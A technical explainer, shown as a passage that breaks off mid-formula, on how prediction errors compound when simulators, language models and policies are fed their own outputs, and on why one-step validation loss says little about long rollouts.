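# How errors accumulate when a learned model is applied to its own outputs, and what one-step validation loss says about it

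## What it means to feed a model its own outputs

Many machine-learning models make one small prediction at a time. A weather model maps the present state of the atmosphere to its state a few hours later, a language model predicts the next word of a text, and a robot controller outputs the next movement of an arm. To get a ten-day forecast, a full page or a folded shirt, people run such a model many times, and each output becomes part of the next input. An error in one output therefore enters the next calculation. The quality of the final result depends on how large the individual errors were and how later steps changed them.

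Developers mostly measure only the size of individual errors. They have the model make single predictions, each from a true recorded input, and compare them with what actually came next. The average error on data held back from training is the validation loss, and developers often use it to choose which checkpoint (the saved weights at one point in training) to keep. A model can have an excellent validation loss and still be useless after a hundred predictions on its own outputs. A model with larger individual errors can also stay more accurate over a long run. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, tested neural networks that simulate a chaotic fluid flow. One network's long runs stayed closer to the truth than a related network's from almost every starting state, even though its individual updates, checked during the runs against a conventional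 numerical solver, were less accurate.

### One loop, three forms

The simplest form of the loop is a simulator. *TRACE* (2026) describes one for granular material. Given the current state of all the particles, a neural network predicts their accelerations, an integrator (ordinary arithmetic) turns these into new positions and velocities, and the result goes back in as the next input. If $\hat f$ stands for the whole procedure and a hat marks anything the model produced, the loop is

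$$\hat x_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat x_t).$$

A world model is a learned simulator that an agent uses to try out actions before taking them. It also predicts each step from its own previous output, together with the action the agent chose.

The update for a language model is slightly different. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write it as $s_{k+1} = \phi(s_k, F_\theta(s_k))$. Here $s_k$ is the text so far, $F_\theta$ is the network, which stays the same on every pass, and $\phi$ is the rule that picks a token (a word or part of a word) and appends it. Because the text only grows, a wrong token stays in the input for as long as the context lasts. In a simulator, the new state replaces the old one, so an old error survives only through its effect on the current state.

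The third form is a policy, a model that chooses actions. Amo Alonso and Pavone write this loop as

$$a_n = \Phi(c_n), \qquad c_{n+1} = \psi(c_n, a_n),$$

where $c_n$ is everything the policy has received so far, $a_n$ is its action, and $\psi$ is the outside world, which nobody trained and which the policy does not control. A run of this kind is a closed-loop run. The policy's inputs are real camera images or real replies from a website, so they are never false in the way a simulator's own state can be. They can be unfamiliar, though. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot that grasps an object slightly askew and then faces a scene that appears in none of the demonstrations it learned from. AI agents built on language models run both loops at once, since each action is itself a text that the model wrote word by word.

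The weights stay fixed in all three loops. Training new models on data that older models generated is a different process, in which the weights change from one generation to the next.

### Scoring one prediction and scoring many

Let $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ be a true sequence and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over data. The one-step loss is the error of a single prediction from a true input:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat f(x_t) - x_{t+1}\rVert^2 .$$

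A language model's one-step validation loss is usually $-\mathbb{E}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is small when the model gives high probability to the word that comes next in the data. The loss for a policy that imitates an expert has the same formula, with the expert's action in place of the word.

Training or scoring a model this way is called teacher forcing. At every position the input is the true one, whatever the model predicted a moment earlier:

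$$\hat x_{t+1} = \hat f(x_t).$$

A rollout starts from a true state, $\hat x_0 = x_0, and then repeatedly applies $\hat x_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat x_t)$, so after the first step the model's input is its own previous prediction $\hat x_t$ instead of the true state $x_t$ used in one-step prediction. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes this gap in systems that write captions for images. These models are given the true previous word during training but their own previous word in use, and errors can then accumulate quickly along the sequence.

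The number of prediction steps over which people use or judge the model is the horizon, $T$. (A prediction step is one application of the model. A training step is one update of its weights, which is another thing altogether.) Between a single prediction and the full horizon lies the k-step validation loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat f^{(k)}(x_t) - x_{t+k}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat f^{(k)}$ means $k$ applications in a row and the data come from the validation set. With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary validation loss. For larger $k$ the true later states serve as targets and never as inputs, a point that Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, spell out for the same formula as a training objective. Training on the error of several successive applications is called unrolled training.

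Last comes the quantity that users care about, the recursive test error:

$$e_T = \lVert \hat x_T - x_T \rVert ,$$

averaged over held-out sequences. Apart from the square, this is the same calculation as the k-step loss with $k = T$. In practice, though, $k$ is small, often 1, and $T$ may be in the hundreds. The practical question is how much the cheap number reveals about the expensive one.

Text needs a different measure of error, because a prompt has no single right continuation. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trains a small model to learn from a large one and adds up the disagreement between their word probabilities, once along the true text and once along text the small model wrote. The difference between the two sums measures the extra disagreement that comes from feeding the small model its own outputs. For policies, people usually count completed tasks.

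Why train on single predictions at all, if the use is a long rollout? Mostly because it is so much easier. For a linear model, as Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, point out, the best one-step fit has a closed formula, while the multi-step objective contains powers of the unknown matrix and has no such solution. For a neural network, unrolled training has to pass gradients back through every application of the model. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, note that memory costs rise with the number of applications and that the gradients tend to vanish or explode. There is also a respectable reason in principle. The probability of a whole sequence is exactly the product of the one-step probabilities,

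$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

so a perfect one-step model would be a perfect model of the sequence. The trouble starts with models that are only nearly perfect.

In the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, *Working with Sequences* fits a linear model to a slow sine wave with random noise added. The model predicts each value from the previous four, and its mean squared error one step ahead is about 0.05, close to the 0.04 that comes from the noise alone. Sixty-four steps ahead, the error is between 0.24 and 0.31, depending on the run, which is half or more of the total variance of the series. The error grows because the model has learned to average its last four inputs, with all four weights close to 1/4. Averaging is a sensible way to reduce noise when the wave moves by at most 0.01 per step, but in a rollout an average can only repeat its current level,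 so the forecast drifts toward a constant while the real wave rises and falls. Two weights near 2 and −1 would continue a noiseless sine wave indefinitely, but they would also multiply the variance of the noise by five, so training on one-step error leads to other weights.

A rise in recursive test error is not by itself evidence of a bad model, because some of it can come from noise that no model could predict. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) gives an example in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent random noise with variance 1. One-step training recovered the 0.9 to within 0.0001. The squared error sixteen steps ahead was still 5.1, compared with about 1 for a single step, because the noise from all sixteen steps accumulates.

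### The basic recurrence

How does the error at one prediction step depend on the error before it? Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in a single prediction from a true input. Let $L$ be its amplification: if two inputs lie a distance $d$ apart, the model's outputs lie at most $L d$ apart. (Mathematicians call such a function $L$-Lipschitz.) Now add and subtract $\hat f(x_t)$, the prediction the model would have made from the true state:

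$$\hat x_{t+1} - x_{t+1} = \big[\hat f(\hat x_t) - \hat f(x_t)\big] + \big[\hat f(x_t) - x_{t+1}\big].$$

The first bracket compares the same model on a wrong input and on the right one, so its size is at most $L e_t$. The second is an ordinary one-step error from a true input, so its size is at most $\epsilon$. Together,

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \epsilon .$$

New error is at most $L$ times old error plus $\epsilon$. Starting from $e_0 = 0$, the ceiling is $\epsilon$ after one prediction step, $\epsilon + L\epsilon$ after two, $\epsilon + L\epsilon + L^2\epsilon$ after three, and in general

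$$e_T \le \epsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}, \qquad \text{or } T\epsilon \text{ when } L = 1 .$$

*ATLAS* (2026) proves the bound in this form for models that plan ahead, but the bound is much older. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) extended it to stochastic environments in its discussion of the "compounding error phenomenon", and showed that no tighter bound of this form exists for linear deterministic models.

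Take $\epsilon = 0.01$ and three values of $L$. The ceilings on the error are:

| Prediction steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 26 |

The one-step error is the same in all three cases. With $L = 0.9$, each existing error shrinks by a tenth at every prediction step, and the total stays below $\epsilon/(1-L) = 0.1$ however long the rollout. With $L = 1$, errors stay the same size, and a hundred of them add up to 1.0. With $L = 1.05$, the first error alone grows to about 1.25 after 100 steps, and the total is 26. A short rollout shows little of this difference, since after ten prediction steps the totals in the best and worst cases differ by only a factor of two.

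An amplification of 1.05 per step is realistic. In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) ran trained models forward for 20 prediction steps from pairs of held-out states and measured the ratio of the final distance between the two states to the initial distance. For models of a swinging pendulum trained without a multi-step loss term, the 95th percentile of that ratio averaged 2.5, close to the 2.65 that an amplification of 1.05 per step would produce over 20 steps.

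Venkatraman and colleagues found the same effect in recordings of a toy slot car on a track. They fitted one linear model by a standard one-step method, and its largest eigenvalue (the factor by which the model multiplies errors in its most sensitive direction) was 1.0122. A second model, retrained on corrections to its own rollouts, had a largest eigenvalue of 0.9986. After 50 prediction steps the two models' errors were nearly equal, at 0.0125 and 0.0120, but after 300 steps the first model's error was 0.54 and the second's was 0.029.

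The recurrence gives an upper bound on the accumulated error. The actual error can be smaller because successive errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The bound also uses a worst-case error, $\epsilon$, whereas validation loss is an average.

### Four ways for errors to build up

Amplification, the $L$ in the recurrence, makes an error in the input larger in the output. Repeated bias can cause harm even when $L$ is 1 or a little less, because the model makes much the same small mistake in the same direction every time, as the sine-wave model does when it fails to follow the curve. Distribution shift makes each error larger because the rollout reaches inputs unlike those in the training data. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes this shift for policies that learn from a teacher's states and then have to act in their own. In text generation, the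 resulting harm is called exposure bias. Self-conditioning is a language model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context already contains some. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed that planting wrong answers in a model's chat history lowered its later accuracy, though models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

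## Theory of error growth when the model predicts a continuous state

The recurrence $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \epsilon$ treats every error as if it pointed in the worst possible direction at every prediction step. When the state is continuous, as for a fluid or a pendulum, calculus gives a sharper account. Write the rollout's error as a vector, $\mathbf{e}_t = \hat x_t - x_t$, and let $\delta_{t+1} = \hat f(x_t) - x_{t+1}$ be the error of a single prediction from the true state. The Jacobian $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\hat f$ at $x_t$: the change in each output variable per unit change in each input variable. While errors are small,

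$$\mathbf{e}_{t+1} \approx J_t\,\mathbf{e}_t + \delta_{t+1},$$

and repeated substitution from $\mathbf{e}_0 = 0$ gives

$$\mathbf{e}_T \approx \delta_T + J_{T-1}\,\delta_{T-1} + J_{T-1}J_{T-2}\,\delta_{T-2} + \dots + J_{T-1}\cdots J_1\,\delta_1 .$$

Each prediction step adds a new error $\delta$, which the Jacobians of all later steps stretch, shrink or rotate. The final error is the sum of these transformed errors. One-step validation loss is the average squared length of the $\delta$s, so it doesn't measure their directions or the Jacobians.

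Suppose a system has two variables, and at every step the Jacobian multiplies an error in the first by 1.05 and an error in the second by 0.9. One model errs by 0.01 per step in the first variable only, and another errs by 0.01 per step in the second only, so both have a one-step squared-error loss of 0.0001. After 100 prediction steps, the first model is off by 26 and the second by 0.10. Two models can also make identical one-step errors but accumulate error at different rates because their Jacobians differ. The loss constrains a model's values at the data points, and two functions with nearly equal values at those points can have quite different slopes there.

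The same sum shows a flaw in one-step training. Li and colleagues point out in *Beyond Myopic World Models* that the one-step loss weights all transitions equally, even though each transition affects the end of a rollout through the product of the later Jacobians. If errors grow by a factor of 1.05 per step, an error in the first step of a 100-step rollout contributes about 125 times as much to the final error as one of the same size in the last step. If errors shrink at each step, the late transitions matter most.

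### Constant bias and random error

When the Jacobians leave errors unchanged ($L = 1$), a hundred errors of 0.01 reach the worst-case total of 1.0 only if they all point in the same direction. A hundred independent errors with mean zero and typical size 0.01 partly cancel. Their variances add, so the typical total is $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$. The one-step loss is 0.0001 in both cases. After 10,000 prediction steps, the total is 100 if the errors all point in the same direction and typically 1 if they are independent.

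Amplification limits how much unbiased errors cancel. With a factor of 1.05 per step, the biased model is off by 26 after 100 steps and the unbiased one by about 4.1. The ratio between the two errors stays near six after that, because the first few errors dominate the sum and are too few to cancel well.

Assuming that errors at different steps are independent is optimistic for a neural network. A deterministic network makes the same error whenever it receives the same input, so it tends to make similar errors on consecutive states of a slowly changing system. Developers can check for constant bias by averaging the signed errors on their validation data, which requires no extra model runs. That average misses a bias that is positive in one region of the state space and negative in another, because the errors cancel. A long rollout may stay in one of those regions, where the bias can accumulate.

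### Lyapunov exponents and the limit set by chaos

A system is chaotic, roughly, when small differences between its states grow exponentially while the states themselves stay within bounds. Lyapunov exponents measure that growth. The largest one is the long-run average growth rate of a small error,

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\log \lVert J_{T-1}\cdots J_0\, v \rVert ,$$

for almost any initial direction $v$. There is one exponent per dimension of the state. As *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) sets out, a theorem by Oseledets guarantees that the limits exist for almost every starting state. A positive exponent marks a direction in which errors grow, a negative one a direction in which they die out.

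If an error of size $\epsilon$ grows at rate $\lambda_1$, it reaches a tolerance $\Delta$ after a time of about

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_1}\log\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}.$$

The time until the error reaches a given size grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks. The Lorenz system of 1963, three equations that describe atmospheric convection in simplified form, has a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.9 per unit of time. If a perfect model of this system starts from a state that is wrong by 0.001, the error reaches 1 after about 7.7 time units. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds about 2.6 time units. Reducing an imperfect model's one-step errors tenfold, which means reducing the squared loss a hundredfold, also adds about 2.6 time units.

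*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) shows that all the behaviours of the basic recurrence can occur at once in one system, with errors growing exponentially in some directions, growing linearly in others and levelling off in the rest. The theorem concerns models that slightly violate a symmetry of the system, but its sum has the same form as the one above.

Exponential growth eventually stops because a chaotic system of this kind stays within a bounded region, its attractor, and so does a good model of it. Once the rollout is no longer correlated with the true sequence, the error is the distance between two unrelated states, and its mean square is twice the variance of the data. A constant forecast of the average state has a mean squared error equal to the variance, so at long range it scores better than even a perfectly realistic simulation.

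Researchers who model chaotic systems therefore often stop trying to match the exact sequence of states. *Watch your neighbors* (Ko, Giraldo and Lee, 2026) describes two alternative goals: the model's long-run statistics should match the real system's, and its Jacobians should match the system's local stretching and contraction.

### Instability that the learned map adds

Chaos accounts only for growth that the true system also has. To separate it from growth that the model adds, let $f$ be the true dynamics and split the error differently from before:

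$$\mathbf{e}_{t+1} = \big[\hat f(\hat x_t) - f(\hat x_t)\big] + \big[f(\hat x_t) - f(x_t)\big].$$

In this split, the true system amplifies the existing error, and the new error is the one the model makes at a state from its own rollout. *Beyond Myopic World Models* bounds the rollout error this way, while Li and colleagues, in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, use the amplification of the learned map. Validation loss alone is not enough for either calculation. It measures the new error at true states, which has to be combined with the learned map's amplification, and developers rarely know that. The true system's amplification may be known from physics, but it has to be combined with errors at the model's own states, which validation data do not contain.

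The states a rollout produces differ from real ones. *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (2026) tested how accurately a linear classifier could distinguish real inputs from those produced by a rollout. Accuracy generally rose with the number of prediction steps, clearly on one standard forecasting dataset but only weakly on a weather dataset.

Much of the error growth still comes from the system being modelled. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained one-step networks on simulated linear systems whose eigenvalues they could set. With eigenvalues well below 1, the error soon levelled off. It rose quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. Of everything they varied, including noise, data and model type, the true dynamics had the strongest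 effect. Some of the error at the plateau was unavoidable, though, because the effect of the random actions changed from run to run in a way no model could learn. Removing the actions cut the error about a hundredfold.

In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on 10,000 states of the Lorenz system, some on one-step error alone and some on the errors of both the predictions and the Jacobians. Both kinds learned the system's equations about equally well on test data. But the standard network trained on one-step error alone had only the positive Lyapunov exponent roughly right and missed the strongly negative one, whose true value is about −14.5. Its three exponents together were off by 9.7, compared with 0.012 for the network also trained on Jacobians. Some of the one-step network's rollouts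 settled into patterns that almost no real trajectory shows.

A wrong negative Lyapunov exponent matters even though errors in that direction die out, because contraction returns a slightly wrong state to the attractor. If the learned map contracts too weakly, or not everywhere, a rollout can drift into regions with no training data.

Park and colleagues also explain how a model can have correct statistics but wrong forecasts. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, if a model's values and derivatives are both close to the true ones, every true trajectory is shadowed by a model trajectory, meaning one that stays near it for all time. But the shadowing trajectory starts from a slightly different state, so a rollout from the true starting state still diverges from the true trajectory.

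When a system has more dimensions, a learned model has more ways to introduce spurious error growth. Wang's learned model of the three-variable Lorenz system matched the true Lyapunov exponent to within 1 to 8%. On a 40-variable system, an ordinary dense network overestimated the largest exponent by a factor of about 3.4. A network with the system's symmetry built in recovered nearly all the exponents from the same amount of data.

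Giving a model several past values as input has a similar effect. The model's state then has more dimensions than the true system, and each extra dimension adds a Lyapunov exponent. *Limits of Learning Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that these extra exponents depend on how the learned map behaves around the true states as well as on them, and that some may be positive. The true states can then form a valid trajectory of the model, but even a tiny disturbance makes the model diverge from it.

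Training on Jacobians requires a simulator that can supply them. Ko and colleagues avoid this by estimating local stretching from recorded data, following how neighbouring points spread out over time. Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, derive a more familiar route. Add random noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each variable to an input, and train the model to match what the true system would do from that disturbed state. For a model that is already fairly accurate, the expected loss is approximately

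$$\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert J_{\hat f}(x) - J_f(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

so noise on the inputs acts as a penalty on wrong slopes. It works only if someone can compute the correct next state for the disturbed input.

Correct slopes at the training states may still not be enough, because slopes vary from state to state. In a 396-variable test by Kang and colleagues, models trained on values and Jacobians entered false high-amplitude states as the researchers increased the external forcing. Models that also learned how the Jacobians vary still produced accurate statistics.

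### Temporary growth in a stable system

Errors can grow substantially even when every eigenvalue is below 1. Take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^n = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^n & n\,0.9^{\,n-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^n \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every error eventually decays toward zero. But the upper right entry of $A^n$ rises from 1 to about 3.9 at $n = 9$ and $n = 10$, then falls to 2.7 at $n = 20$ and 0.29 at $n = 50$. An error of 0.01 in the second variable therefore produces an error of about 0.039 in the first, because at first each step adds more error from the second variable than the first variable loses through decay.

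In a rollout, every prediction step adds a new error, so these temporary increases overlap. A constant error of 0.01 per step produces a permanent error of 1.0 in the first variable if it enters through the second, but only 0.1 if it enters through the first. Judging by the eigenvalue alone, we would expect 0.1 in both cases. The worst-case recurrence gives a bound too large to be useful. The largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector in one step is 1.53, and with $L = 1.53$ the ceiling after 100 steps is about $5 \times 10^{16}$.

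Matrices that behave this way are non-normal, meaning that $A^\top A \neq A A^\top$. Normal matrices have perpendicular eigenvectors and never stretch a vector by more than their largest eigenvalue in absolute value. A learned simulator's Jacobian also changes from state to state, which can make errors grow. For example, applying either $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ or $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ twice turns every error into zero, but alternating between them multiplies some errors by four every two steps.

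Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, argue that this mechanism drives much of the drift in neural simulators. They add two penalties to the ordinary one-step loss:

$$\lVert J_{t+1}J_t v - J_t J_{t+1} v\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert J_t^\top J_t v - J_t J_t^\top v\rVert^2 ,$$

where $v$ is a random vector. The first penalty pushes successive Jacobians to commute, which means that their order makes no difference. The second pushes each one to be normal. If both were zero, the Jacobians would share one set of perpendicular directions, and no error could grow faster than the largest eigenvalue allows. To save computation, the penalties apply to Jacobians of the network's inner layers, and only on some training steps. They lengthen training by 10 to 30% and leave the cost of a rollout unchanged.

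The theory is weaker than the experiments. The paper's main theorem bounds the growth of errors when the two penalties are small, but it assumes that no Jacobian lengthens any vector. Under that assumption errors cannot grow, even temporarily, so the theorem does not cover the case that motivates the method.

Pervez and Locatello trained otherwise identical networks with and without the penalties. The Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes shallow-water waves, is the cleanest test because it is not chaotic, so exponential divergence there comes from the learned map. The other tests used a chaotic two-dimensional flow and FourCastNet, an existing weather model that they trained further on three years of its original training data.

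| Test | Early error, without / with penalties | Late error, without / with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow-water waves, Fourier network (mean squared error, normalised in the late column) | 1 step: 0.00000015 / 0.00000069 | 200 steps: 0.31 / 0.0015 |
| Same equation, U-Net, up to three waves after training on one (normalised squared error) | 50 steps: 0.0002 / 0.016 | 5,000 steps: 1.8 / 0.061 |
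| Two-dimensional flow (root mean square) | 1 step: 0.0040 / 0.0028 | 199 steps: 6.0 / 0.67 |
| FourCastNet, air temperature near the ground, 2018 (kelvin) | 1 day: 0.95 / 0.97 | 10 days: 16.2 / 4.5 |

The Fourier network whose rollout failed had the better validation loss, by a factor of more than four. In the two-dimensional flow, the penalised network was slightly better even at one step, so choosing by validation loss would have picked the right model. The researchers scaled the data in that test to unit variance, so a realistic but unrelated flow would be off by about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. The unpenalised network's late error of 6.0 is therefore too large to come from chaos alone, and pictures of its rollout show vortices several times too strong.

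The original FourCastNet weather model had a ten-day temperature error of 7.5 kelvin. Extra training with the penalty reduced this error by 41% for 2018 and 28% for 2019, but it did not improve forecasts of wind and pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere.

Pervez and Locatello compared their method with unpenalised training and with PDE-Refiner, which improves each prediction over several passes through the network. They did not test it against a plain penalty on the size of the Jacobians, so part of the benefit may come from general damping. The idea itself also carries a risk, because some real systems have temporary growth that a model ought to reproduce. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) report that a related penalty made long rollouts steadier without reducing one-step accuracy, but they combined it with two other changes to training.

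### Predicting k steps at once

In direct prediction, developers train a model $g_k$ to map $x_t$ straight to $x_{t+k}$, rather than applying a one-step model $k$ times. No predicted state becomes an input, so the error does not involve a product of Jacobians. Unrolled training is a compromise that still applies a one-step model repeatedly, but trains it on the error of the resulting multi-step predictions.

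With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model that predicts $x_{t+k}$ directly from $x_t$ does at least as well as a one-step model applied $k$ times, because it can represent the function that the repeated steps compute. *Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models* (2026) proves that, for models that are linear in corrections to a planned sequence of actions, dropping the recursive structure cannot raise the lowest achievable multi-step squared error. The theorem compares the best model in each class and doesn't cover whether limited data is enough to find that model.

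Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, work out how each method's error depends on the amount of data for stable linear systems with random noise. When the full state is observed, all three methods converge to the truth as the number of data points $N$ grows, with an excess error proportional to $1/N$. The constant is smallest for the one-step model, larger for unrolled training and largest for direct prediction. The gap between the direct and one-step models widens with the horizon because the direct model must estimate a separate set of coefficients for every horizon, while the one-step model reuses a single set.

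The order reverses when the model sees only part of the state. In Somalwar and colleagues' example, which uses the matrix $A$ from above, the model receives only a noisy measurement of the first variable. The best one-step forecast is 0.99 times the current measurement, although the system's eigenvalues are 0.9. A rollout therefore decays far too slowly, predicting 0.80 times the current measurement twenty steps ahead when the best forecast is 0.37 times. The rollout's squared error is larger than that of always predicting the long-run average.

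The one-step loss does not reveal this problem. The one-step error is only about 2% of the variance, the lowest possible for a forecast from the same measurement. Collecting more data would not help, because the input lacks the necessary information. Direct prediction finds the factor 0.37 by fitting the data at that distance. Giving the one-step model several past measurements would address the cause, since together they contain some information about the hidden variable.

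*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) splits a forecast's expected error into unavoidable noise, the shortfall of the best model in the class, and the error from estimating that model with limited data. For a linear model with two past values and a horizon of two steps, it shows that recursive and direct forecasts have the same shortfall, because some choice of one-step coefficients always reproduces the best two-step forecast. This seems to conflict with the result of Somalwar and colleagues, but they analyse the coefficients that one-step training finds, which need not be the ones that reproduce the best two-step forecast.

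For recursive forecasts, Green and colleagues show that the estimation error is approximately the one-step estimation error times an amplification factor. This factor comes from a different Jacobian, which measures how the multi-step forecast responds to small changes in the model's coefficients. For nonlinear models, the error from what the model cannot represent can be smaller with either recursive or direct forecasting, since applying a network repeatedly can produce more complicated functions than applying it once. In their test on real data, tiny networks forecasting two steps ahead did better on average with recursion, but their results varied more between training runs. Two steps is too short a horizon to conclude much about long rollouts. In their simulations, direct prediction did better when the noise was in the measurements, and recursion did better when it was in the system itself,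 which is consistent with the results on partly hidden states.

Direct prediction needs more data, and the map from the current state to the state $k$ steps ahead becomes harder to learn as $k$ grows. *Beyond Myopic World Models* describes this as moving the problem from use to training. In a chaotic system, the map's slopes grow exponentially with $k$, and two nearly identical inputs can have opposite outputs. A model trained on squared error then does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. At long range, this averaging alone can halve the model's squared error relative to a realistic rollout, even if the model has learned nothing more about the dynamics.

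In tests on simulated robots, the direct model from the same paper had a squared error of 0.45 at 100 steps for a running cheetah under a trained controller, compared with 11.0 for a recursive simulator. With random actions at 200 steps, twice the longest horizon in its training, the direct model had the larger error, 0.51 compared with 0.32. For a hopping robot with random actions, its error on a single step was about 35 times that of the recursive simulator.

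### What remains unknown when only the validation loss is known

Validation loss is an average, so it can be low even when the model makes rare large errors. A mean squared error of 0.0001 could come from an error of 0.01 at every state, or from an error of 1 at one state in ten thousand and none elsewhere. In the second case, many short rollouts would be perfect, but a long one would eventually reach the bad state.

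A model with a lower worst-case error bound may still have a larger actual error, so these bounds cannot be used to rank models. Whether direct or recursive prediction is more accurate depends on whether the input contains the full state. One-step loss can be low whether or not it does, as the example with the hidden variable shows.

A developer who has access to the model can estimate how fast errors grow without running a rollout, by using automatic differentiation to compute the product of the Jacobians along a held-out true sequence. Wang applied this kind of calculation to several published world models and compared the results with how quickly their rollouts actually diverged. The two agreed to within about 6% for models in which errors grow, but the method gives no usable horizon for models in which errors shrink. It also describes the learned map only near the states where the derivatives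 are computed, and a rollout that has drifted may no longer be near those states.

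## Theory of error growth when the model chooses among actions or words

When a model picks a word from a vocabulary, or a controller chooses whether to brake, the choice either matches the right one or doesn't, so there is no small error whose growth a Jacobian could describe. Theory for such models is instead based on the number of mistakes and how much each one worsens the rest of the run.

Most of this theory comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the developer trains the policy on the recordings with teacher forcing, without further access to the expert or the environment. Text generation fits this description if we treat the writers of the training text as the expert and each word as an action.

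### One mistake can cost the rest of the run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon $T$, the number of steps in a run. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be how often the policy's action at step $t$ differs from the expert's in states taken from the expert's runs, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps. This $\epsilon$ is a one-step validation loss that counts mistakes (the 0-1 loss).

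Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the validation data contain no information about what the learner will do. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ units. Summing over the time of the first mistake gives

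$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon .$$

With a mistake rate of 0.001 per step and a horizon of 100 steps, a learner that can never undo a mistake makes about 5 wrong steps per run on average, because roughly one run in ten contains a mistake and the average mistake ruins half the run. A learner that undoes each mistake at once averages 0.1 wrong steps. At a horizon of 1,000 steps, the averages are 368 and 1.

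The ceiling $T^2\epsilon$ is 10 for the 100-step run, twice the cost just calculated. The learner reaches it only if all its mistakes fall on the first step. For example, suppose the expert always turns onto a good road at a junction, but the learner takes the wrong turn in one run out of ten. It never recovers, because no demonstration shows the bad road. On the good road it drives perfectly. Its mistake rate on the expert's states, averaged over 100 steps, is only 0.001, but one run in ten costs the full 100 units, so the average cost is 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes an example from the 2010 paper with exactly this cost, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

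Something similar happens in plain sequence prediction. Suppose each symbol in a sequence, 0 or 1, should copy the one before, and the model flips it with probability $\epsilon$. Under teacher forcing, its error rate is $\epsilon$ at every position. In a rollout, one flip makes all the following symbols wrong until another flip happens to put them right. The expected number of wrong symbols is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12 ,$$

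a formula that Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen (2006). With $\epsilon = 0.001$ it comes to 4.7 wrong symbols out of 100, and to about 4,750 out of 10,000, which is nearly as bad as guessing.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading $T$ in these formulas as an effective horizon, the length of time over which a single mistake can still matter, rather than the full length of the run. If the learner always returns to the expert's path within ten steps of a mistake, a 1,000-step run with a mistake rate of 0.001 per step has one mistake on average and loses at most about 10 units.

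### Recoverability and DAgger

A problem is recoverable if, when the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over, the total task loss rises by no more than some small number $u$, however long the run. If the wrong action makes a car drift toward the kerb, $u$ might be a few units, but if it sends the car over a cliff, the car incurs loss at every remaining step of the run.

Ross and colleagues prove that

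$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u\,T\,\epsilon' ,$$

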